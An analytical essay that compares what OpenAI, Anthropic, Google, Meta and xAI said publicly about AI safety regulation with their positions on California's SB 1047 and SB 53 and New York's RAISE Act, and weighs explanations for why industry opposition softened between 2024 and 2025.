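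OpenAI probably had several reasons for its request. It wanted to show regulators and investors that it was taking the July incident seriously, and it would benefit if competitors had to match its spending. Kimura himself thought that the rules could both help OpenAI and be necessary. Incumbents would have gained more directly from SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers but left smaller companies with less powerful models liable under ordinary law. OpenAI backed that bill only four months before it asked California to be stricter.

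## How the positions compare with the companies' public statements on risk

In 2023, before any of the three bills existed, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both told the US Senate that companies should have to pass safety tests before releasing a powerful model. None of the three bills went that far, yet OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic wanted it weakened. Whether this was inconsistent depends on how closely SB 1047 matched what Altman and Amodei had each asked for, and on what their companies had promised elsewhere.

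### Sam Altman

In written testimony to the Senate in May 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called it vital that companies test powerful models before release, use outside testers as well as their own, and publish the results (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, 2023). He wanted the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. At the hearing, he proposed a new federal agency to license and audit models, according to Fortune (2025). He also told a senator that a model should have to pass specific safety tests before release.

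SB 1047 included testing and outside audits but no licences. Four professors who supported the bill stressed this in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) and called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

Altman had asked for federal rules, so OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a state bill, did not strictly contradict him. OpenAI also wrote to Senator Wiener that it had "been clear about our support for federal regulation".

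Altman reversed himself more clearly at a hearing in May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" would be, and Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). A licence is a form of prior approval, so Altman was rejecting something close to his own proposal. A preference for federal over state regulation could not explain this reversal, because the hearing was about federal policy.

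Cruz's question was loaded because he had just wrongly described SB 1047 as a "California DMV for AI model registration", and Altman did not correct him. Altman also told another senator that self-regulation was not sufficient and that "some policy is good". He said he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works, but did not say what he had learned.

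Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also warned the senators against pre-approval, although Microsoft had called for federal licences in 2023. The fact that both companies dropped the idea suggests that the politics had changed as well as Altman's mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was doing his best to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes", which were very different under President Trump. He is probably at least partly right. By September 2026 OpenAI was again asking Congress to require models to pass tests before release.

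### Dario Amodei

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (July 2023), Amodei described a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. They found that the AI systems of the time could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed for a biological attack, though "incompletely and unreliably". He thought there was a substantial risk that systems would be able to supply all the missing pieces within two to three years.

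He therefore wanted Congress to require new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release, overseen by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. He accepted that this might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development and that the slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

In 2024 Anthropic asked California not to judge the contents of a company's safety plan until after a catastrophe, a large retreat from its position in 2023. It justified waiting by arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Amodei had described the same uncertainty to the Senate in 2023, saying the science of testing was "in its infancy", but he had concluded that the government should pay for better research on testing while it set up the rules.

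Dario Amodei also changed his view of when regulation should come. In 2023 he compared the AI models of the near future to cars and aeroplanes, and wanted tests of those models to be mandatory. In his August 2024 letter, he suggested waiting perhaps two to three years for such rules, although he now thought the danger was closer.

Anthropic's later conduct is easier to reconcile with Amodei's 2023 testimony. The company endorsed SB 53, which requires much less than he wanted then, but endorsing a weaker bill did not contradict his testimony. In 2026 the company again asked for the government to have the power to stop dangerous releases.

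### Elon Musk, Google and Meta

Musk's position on a bill matched his call for regulation more closely than any other leader's did. In an August 2024 post supporting SB 1047, which Fortune reproduced, he said AI should be regulated "just as we regulate any product/technology that is a potential risk". But he was speaking for himself, and xAI took no known position on the later bills. xAI's claim in court that developing a model is protected expression is also in tension with his view that AI should be regulated like any other risky product, because governments can regulate products much more freely than speech.

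Google's leaders asked for regulation in more general terms. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an economics paper, reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a template for AI rules. It also reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate the companies that build products on general-purpose models instead of the companies that make the models. Google's objections to SB 1047 fit that position, since the bill would have regulated model makers. Because Google's leaders had not said that regulation should apply to the company's own models, they had room to oppose a particular bill.

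Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not appear to have asked for licences or compulsory tests, and Meta's leaders usually emphasised the benefits of open models. When Meta joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024, its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said that "democratizing access" to the technology was essential, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Meta's opposition to SB 1047 was consistent with these statements but harder to reconcile with the commitments themselves.

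### What the companies had promised in writing

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, set out in its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack major new models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish a report on each significant release, including the safety tests. They intended the promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so they signed expecting that laws might follow. The original commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4.

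Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, went further in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France early the next year. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached one. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

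Three months later, OpenAI, Google and Meta were criticising a California bill with a similar purpose. The table compares these promises with the main duties in the two California bills.

| Duty | Bill | Had the companies promised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Both | Yes, at Seoul |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | SB 53 | Yes, to the White House, for significant releases |
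| Explain how unreleased models are protected from theft | SB 53 | Yes, as part of the Seoul framework |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | SB 1047 | Yes, at Seoul, but each company would set its own limit |
| Report safety incidents to the state | Both | No, only to work towards sharing information on risks |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | SB 1047 | No, only to have outsiders test models |
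| Be able to shut a model down | SB 1047 | No |
| Check the identity of some cloud customers | SB 1047 | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Both | No |
| Face penalties for violations | Both | No |

The large developers had therefore already agreed to publish most of what SB 53 requires them to publish. Its other main duties, such as incident reports, were new. SB 1047 went well beyond the companies' promises, and a company could have objected to its audits or its checks on cloud customers without contradicting its Seoul commitments. OpenAI's letter did not object to either.

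The Seoul commitments and SB 1047 both called for companies to hold back a dangerous model, but they differed on who would have the final say about the danger. At Seoul the companies said governments would have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate", but each company would decide whether its model had crossed one. Under SB 1047 a court could have disagreed with the company. This should matter little to a company that expects to keep its promise, unless it fears that a court would misjudge the risk, which is a reasonable fear when the science of testing is immature.

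### The former employees' letter

Two days after OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. Both had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), they wrote that AI developers had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. In their view, the main difference was that the bill would make the companies show the public that they were keeping their word.

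They also gave reasons not to rely on OpenAI's word. They wrote that when they resigned, the company demanded that they give up the right ever to criticise it or risk losing millions of dollars in vested shares. They said OpenAI had violated its own safety procedures by releasing GPT-4 in India and had suffered a major security breach despite claiming "strict internal security controls". They dismissed the warning that companies would leave California because OpenAI had given a similar warning about the EU's AI Act and had not left Europe.

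They said Altman had called for regulation but opposed it now that "actual regulation is on the table", and that OpenAI's complaints were not constructive and did not seem to be in good faith. They disagreed with some of Anthropic's requests but praised the company for raising specific concerns and then judging the result fairly.

Saunders and Kokotajlo overstated how much of SB 1047 the companies had agreed to. The companies had not promised yearly audits, a shutdown capability or whistleblower protection. Saunders and Kokotajlo's argument fits SB 53, which had not yet been written, much better. But they were right that the companies had agreed to the core of SB 1047, which was to publish a safety plan and not release a dangerous model. A company that opposes the whole bill without naming the parts that go beyond its promises invites the suspicion that it does not want those promises enforced.

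OpenAI replied that it disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. Its best defence was its stated preference for federal rules, but Saunders and Kokotajlo had already argued that the federal bills it cited would do nothing to stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.

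In September 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). That is a small number for companies of that size, and it includes people who had left, but it shows that some of the people who worked on the technology thought their employers were wrong about the bill.

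### How well the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. A company gets a point only if its own public documents show that it did what the indicator describes.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all scored at least 60. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, so a company that scored zero may still have had security measures. The study measures only what a company can show the public.

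These scores don't predict which companies supported regulation. OpenAI had the best documented record of keeping its promises, but it opposed SB 1047. Its score makes it harder to dismiss the 2023 commitments as empty talk, and it weakens the argument that the bill's core duties would have burdened the company heavily.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose president criticised Anthropic's proposals on SB 1047, publishes a broader rating. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing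 grade.

The area closest to the leaders' warnings is "existential safety", or how well a company has prepared for the worst failures of advanced AI. No company scored above D+ there, and six of the nine failed. The institute campaigns for stronger regulation, and grades like these depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. None of the six areas focuses on lobbying, so a good grade does not show that a company responded well to a particular bill. Musk's company failed the index, although he had supported SB 1047.

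According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if a model reached a danger threshold, and called this "moving the goalposts". The Seoul promise allows changes that a company explains, so weakening a pledge does not necessarily break that promise. But these changes are a good reason not to treat a voluntary promise as a substitute for a law.

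SB 53 solves only part of this problem, because it punishes a company for breaking its framework but not for openly weakening it. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. If only the Seoul commitments had applied, the accusation would have carried no threat of a state fine.

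### Four explanations

People have offered four main explanations for the gap between the companies' statements and their conduct. The companies may sincerely prefer federal law, object to details of particular bills, call for regulation mainly as public relations, or support only the rules that help them compete. All four can be partly true of one company, but they lead to different expectations of what it will do.

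A company that sincerely prefers federal law should ask the federal government for roughly the same duties it opposes in California. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had "consistently argued" for federal guidelines. It had consistently favoured federal action, but the guidelines it wanted changed from licences in 2023 to voluntary testing in March 2025. A preference for federal law therefore explains its letter on SB 1047 but not its March 2025 requests. Anthropic's record fits that preference better, since it kept asking for a federal law with real duties, opposed the moratorium that offered none, and supported state bills in the meantime.

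If a company's real objection is to a bill's details, it should name them and soften its position when the legislature fixes them. Anthropic did both in 2024. Meta's record looks similar, since it raised detailed objections to SB 1047 and later praised SB 53, but it praised SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. Because a company can always find another detail to dislike, the best evidence that its objection is to the details is a promise made before it knows what the legislature will change. Anthropic's conditional offer on SB 1047 is the only clear example.

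If the public relations explanation is right, companies would be enthusiastic about regulation in general but resist bills that might pass. Altman's two Senate appearances fit this well, as does OpenAI's habit in 2025 of praising state laws once the outcome was settled. But OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in May 2026 before the state Senate had voted, which counts against the explanation.

Testing this explanation properly would require comparing what companies said in public with what they asked for in private, and most records of the private requests are missing. Academic studies tend to use the public record instead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, the series in which Altman and Amodei testified, to identify the shared ideas about AI that dominated them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026)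 examines the comments that outsiders send to regulators. These methods can show how companies argue in public, but not whether their lobbyists argued the opposite in private meetings with legislators.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* sets out the economists' version of the competitive-interest explanation, in which large developers lobby for rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. This explanation fits these bills poorly, because their thresholds spare most small companies and the largest companies mostly opposed SB 1047. The closest thing to evidence for it is the trade associations' complaint that SB 53 spared small developers, but the associations may just have been looking for arguments against the bill.

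The other version is that companies support rules they already follow so that their rivals have to catch up. This fits Anthropic on SB 53 and OpenAI's request for compulsory monitoring in August 2026. This motive is hard to tell apart from sincerity, because a company that believes in a precaution will usually adopt it first and then want everyone else to. Better evidence would be a company backing a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, or opposing one that burdens its rivals more. Anthropic's 2026 request for a way to block dangerous models comes close to the first, since a leading developer is more likely than most to build such a model. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is an example of the second, because the bill would have burdened Meta, with its open models, more than OpenAI. A company thinking only about its rivals might have welcomed the bill, so OpenAI's opposition looks more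 like an ordinary reluctance to be regulated.

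## Why opposition softened between 2024 and 2025

The table gives the position each of the five frontier developers took in its own name. "As passed" means the RAISE Act of June 2025, and "as signed" means the replacement text Governor Hochul and the sponsors agreed on in December.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | No formal position; sought an exemption, then welcomed the law after Newsom signed it | No public position found | Welcomed |
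| Anthropic | Support if amended; later said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, without endorsing | Endorsed before the vote | No official position; a co-founder criticised it | Welcomed |
| Google | Criticised in a letter | No public position found | No public position found, though it lobbied | No public position found |
| Meta | Criticised in a letter | No formal position; praised the law after Newsom signed it | No public position found, though it lobbied | No public position found |
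| xAI | No company position found; Elon Musk said California should probably pass it | No public position found | No public position found | No public position found |

Anthropic and OpenAI clearly changed their positions. Google and Meta stopped criticising in public, but that does not show that they agreed. CPO Magazine's *California’s Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections* describes California as "seemingly making peace" with Meta and OpenAI. The word "seemingly" is justified because neither company backed SB 53 before the legislature voted.

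Trade associations also softened their opposition, but less. In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix SB 1047. A year later the Chamber's position on SB 53 was "oppose unless amended". San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to SB 1047, compared with nine on the last committee register for SB 53. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because only 21 organisations had registered against SB 1047 by June 2024, before the public fight over it began, and SB 53 never set off a fight of that size.

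Public opinion can't explain the change, because it seems to have favoured regulation in both years. In an interview published as *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Senator Wiener said that polls on SB 1047, including one that supporters and opponents ran together, found support of nearly 80 per cent. One of the hosts doubted that polls on such an unfamiliar subject mean much.

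### The bills changed

In the same interview, Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law, said "That didn't fly", and described SB 53 as a transparency law. This change from liability to transparency is the obvious explanation for the softer opposition. It can be tested against Anthropic's letter of July 2024, which listed what one frontier developer would accept a year before Wiener added the main provisions of SB 53.

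The table compares Anthropic's main requests with SB 53 as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it just before the final vote.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The company writes its own safety plan, and the state does not prescribe the contents | The company writes its own framework on ten set subjects, with no required standard | Met |
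| Publish an edited plan and keep a copy for five years | Publish the framework, explain any redactions and keep the redacted material for five years | Met |
| No new regulator | Existing state offices receive reports and advise the legislature | Met |
| Before harm, act only on a missing or ignored plan, false statements, or imminent catastrophic risk | Fines for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or breaking the framework | Mostly met, but with no power over imminent risk |
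| 15 days to report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Met |
| Whistleblower rules cover employees, not contractors | Only employees who work on critical safety risks | Met, and narrower than requested |
| Whistleblower rules cover only reports about the safety plan | Also cover serious dangers from catastrophic risk | Not met |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and drop the catch-all category of harm | Excludes lawful federal activity and has no catch-all | Met |
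| Drop checks on cloud customers | None | Met |
| Liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | None | Missing |

In August 2024 the legislature refused four of Anthropic's requests outright: the 15-day deadline, an end to checks on cloud customers, the military exclusion, and whistleblower rules limited to the safety plan. SB 53 meets the first three. Some details match exactly, such as the 15 days and the five years. Wiener's staff may have worked from Anthropic's letter, but the matches don't prove it, because other companies could have asked for the same things.

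The law protects whistleblower reports on more subjects than Anthropic had wanted, but it protects fewer people because late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Anthropic had asked only that the rules focus on developers' direct employees, not that they exclude most of those employees.

SB 53 gave the state less power in several places than Anthropic had been willing to accept. Anthropic had accepted that the state could act against an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires developers to warn the authorities of an incident that puts lives in imminent danger, but it gives the attorney general no special power to stop the incident. Anthropic would also have let a state agency raise the computing threshold, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

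SB 53 contains some duties that were not in Anthropic's offer. Developers must publish a report with each new model. The largest must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use and give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Anthropic was already publishing long reports on its models, though, and could use them to meet the first requirement.

### The liability that disappeared

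Anthropic had cared most about liability for catastrophes, which is missing from the table. Its lobbyist Hank Dempsey called such liability "the core of the proposal".

Suppose a company writes a weak framework with one cursory test of whether its model could help make a biological weapon. It runs the test as promised, publishes the result and releases the model, which later helps a terrorist kill hundreds of people. Under Dempsey's proposal, a court would have compared the framework with best practice, and the company would have been partly liable if the framework's weakness had materially contributed to the attack. Under SB 53, the company has broken no rule, so the state cannot fine it. If it had skipped the test, the state could have fined it at most $1 million.

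San Francisco Public Press divided the $1 million maximum fine by the 50 casualties in the law's definition of a catastrophe and got $20,000 a life. This is a little unfair, because a company can be fined for breaching its duties even if no one dies, but it gives a reasonable idea of how weakly the fine would deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

The victims' families could still sue for ordinary negligence. Dempsey described the version of the 2024 bill he wanted as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law", so without it their case is harder but not impossible.

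Anthropic had proposed that the state stop judging safety plans in advance and that courts judge them after a disaster instead. SB 53 adopted the first part of that proposal but not the second. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it listed three ways to strengthen it later, and none involved liability. The company may have concluded after the veto that no liability bill could pass. It still cared about liability, since in 2026 it fought the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits.

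If Wiener's own account is right, SB 53 is weaker still. He agreed with his interviewers that a company could comply by disclosing that it had no safety policy, though he expected public criticism to deter companies from doing so. His account seems to conflict with the law's text, which requires the largest developers to write a framework and follow it. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would also have required a plan.

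The changes in the bill therefore almost completely explain Anthropic's endorsement. They also help explain why Meta dropped its criticism, since it had feared liability for altered copies of its open models.

The changes to the bill explain OpenAI's behaviour less well. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI objected mainly to state officials handling national security risks such as biological weapons. Of that state oversight, SB 53 dropped only the proposed Board of Frontier Models. It still covers those risks, and California's attorney general still enforces it. If that was OpenAI's main reason for opposing SB 1047, the company had nearly as much reason to oppose SB 53. Either the duties and penalties had mattered more to OpenAI than it admitted in 2024, or something outside the bill had changed.

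New York offers a second test, because the text of the RAISE Act changed while the state and the sponsors stayed the same. According to City & State, Hochul's negotiators used California's law as the base. OpenAI and several industry groups then welcomed the result. The new text was both milder than the old one and closer to SB 53, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more to them. Tech:NYC praised only the alignment with California, saying it gave companies working across state lines "clearer expectations". Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The industry's response to identical strict laws in several states would show which change mattered more, but no such laws existed in 2025.

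### The governor's experts

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a working group on frontier models. Wiener said the group included two opponents of the bill and one person more sympathetic to it. Opponents could not easily dismiss a new bill based on the group's report as the work of AI safety campaigners.

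Wiener planned SB 53 around the group's report. He told Frazier and colleagues that he first included only the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. He added the rest once the group had reported. When he expanded the bill on 9 July 2025, his office presented the new provisions as drawing on the group's recommendations.

Anthropic cited the group when it endorsed the bill. The trade associations' use of the report is better evidence of its influence, because they still opposed the bill. In 2024 they had called for a national approach. In their September 2025 letter, which the committee reprinted, they asked for SB 53 to be "better aligned" with the experts' findings. By arguing about how California should regulate, they more or less conceded that the state had the right to do so.

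The associations used the experts' report selectively. It supported their objection to the revenue threshold, because the experts had warned against judging developers by their size. The associations also quoted it against SB 53's summaries of internal risks, but the passage they quoted is about public disclosure of specific weaknesses, and SB 53 keeps the summaries confidential. In their published arguments, the associations did not ask for the outside audits that the experts had favoured and the legislature had removed.

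The report gave the bill credibility, but its recommendations were not binding on anyone. It probably mattered most to Newsom, who would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had commissioned. That may have influenced the companies indirectly, since they had less to gain from fighting a bill he was likely to sign.

The contrast with 2024 can also be overstated. Critics of SB 1047 complained that Wiener had drafted it in secret with one side. Wiener says he published an outline in 2023, sent it to venture capitalists and technology executives, and heard almost nothing back, and that some people who saw a later draft called it reasonable and then opposed the bill. He is defending his own conduct, but if his account is right, consultation alone does not explain why opposition softened. He also says that both supporters and opponents came to describe SB 1047 as a much bigger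 bill than the one he wrote. A report from a panel that included critics of SB 1047 may have made it harder to exaggerate SB 53 in the same way.

### The European Code

By the summer of 2025, the EU Code of Practice called for much of the work that SB 53 would require. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Any model large enough for SB 53 would also fall under that presumption if its developer offered it in Europe.

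This supports the view that SB 53 would cost large developers little, but it doesn't show that low costs lead to support. OpenAI cited the Code as a reason for California to exempt the company, and did not endorse the bill even after the legislature cut it back.

Meta fits less well with the explanation that companies accepted SB 53 because they were already doing the work for Europe. It refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025 but praised SB 53 that autumn. If the explanation were right, Meta should have been among the most hostile companies.

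Anthropic did not rely on the Code either when it endorsed SB 53. It pointed to the leading developers' existing practices, most of which predated 2025. OpenAI and Google already had safety plans when they opposed or criticised SB 1047. Existing practices made SB 53 easier to accept only because the bill required little beyond them.

### The revenue threshold

Much of the opposition in 2024 came from start-ups and their investors. The Markup reported that more than 130 founders and the start-up incubator Y Combinator signed a letter against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles".

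Wiener said at the time that he was not trying to regulate start-ups (Transformer, *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*). Start-ups' worry about the bill was exaggerated but had some basis. Hardly any of them could spend $100 million on a training run, but a state agency could later have changed the computing threshold, and many start-ups built on open models whose makers might have stopped releasing them.

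Founders can more easily trust SB 53's $500 million revenue test because they can check it against their company's accounts and only the legislature can change it. No start-up group or venture capital firm is among the nine opponents on the September register, which is the best evidence that the test reassured them.

The timing gives less support to the idea that a higher revenue threshold softened opposition. The main trade associations held the same formal positions before and after the legislature raised the threshold from $100 million. Anthropic had itself proposed $100 million, so it did not need the increase.

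The test also gave the five large developers no direct benefit. A newcomer with rich investors and little revenue gets lighter duties than they do, which a company thinking only of its rivals would dislike. But the test probably took away one of their arguments. In 2024, Meta's chief AI scientist could say that Meta would be fine but start-ups would die. In 2025, a large developer opposing SB 53 would have had to object on its own behalf to publishing a safety plan, which most of them had promised to do anyway.

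### The failed moratorium

The Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws on 1 July 2025. Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days later, and OpenAI wrote to Newsom within six weeks of the vote. After the vote, companies could no longer hope that Congress would soon override any law California passed, and had to expect state law to be the only binding American law on frontier safety for some time.

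This best explains why OpenAI, which in March had asked the federal government to exempt it from state rules, asked a governor in August for state rules it could accept. It also explains why the companies cared so much about consistent rules across states.

But the moratorium's defeat also gave companies a reason to fight harder in the states. Meta put its first $20 million into a California election committee that summer. The defeat explains why companies turned to state capitals, but not why OpenAI offered terms to a governor while Meta paid to elect friendlier legislators.

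The proposed moratorium does not explain Anthropic's position on SB 53. Anthropic had lobbied against it, and would have had a reason to back SB 53 whether or not Congress passed the moratorium.

Andrews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act despite Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Hochul signed the act a week after the order, as Axios noted. This is further evidence against the idea that companies accepted state laws only because Washington offered no way to avoid them, since the order should then have weakened their support. The evidence is fairly weak, because a company may well have preferred a mild state law to years of litigation.

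### The associations that never came round

None of these explanations accounts for the trade associations, which still opposed SB 53 in September 2025 even though they had won most of what they asked for. SB 53 contains none of the four things that the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) attacked in particular when it requested a veto of SB 1047: "unrealistic guarantees" of safety, liability regardless of fault, identity checks on cloud customers, and shutdown requirements.

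The associations' positions did not change while the legislature was cutting the bill, either. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the Chamber of Commerce and its allies as "opposed unless amended", and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed outright. The September analysis, written after the cuts, lists the same positions. The joint letter from the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association discusses the text "as amended September 5th", so their listed position, at least, was not out of date.

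Some of the associations' remaining objections went beyond anything Anthropic had asked for. The associations wanted more flexibility than a fixed 15-day deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic had proposed in 2024, although SB 53 lets a company amend a report after filing it. They also wanted companies to be exempt from disclosing anything that would include confidential information, rather than having to publish documents and explain the redactions.

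An association has less reason than a company to say it is satisfied, because its most reluctant members may set its position. Staying officially opposed "unless amended" also lets it keep asking for amendments. SB 53 would not cover many of its members, but they might reasonably worry about the next bill.

Large developers also risked less by opposing SB 53 through an association. A company that attacked the bill in its own name would have been attacking a duty to publish what it had largely promised at Seoul that it would publish. In 2024 Google and Meta wrote their own letters and also belonged to associations that fought SB 1047. In 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which both belong, was still writing letters, but neither company is known to have sent one of its own. Some of the apparent softening by Google and Meta may only mean that they left the objecting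 to their association.
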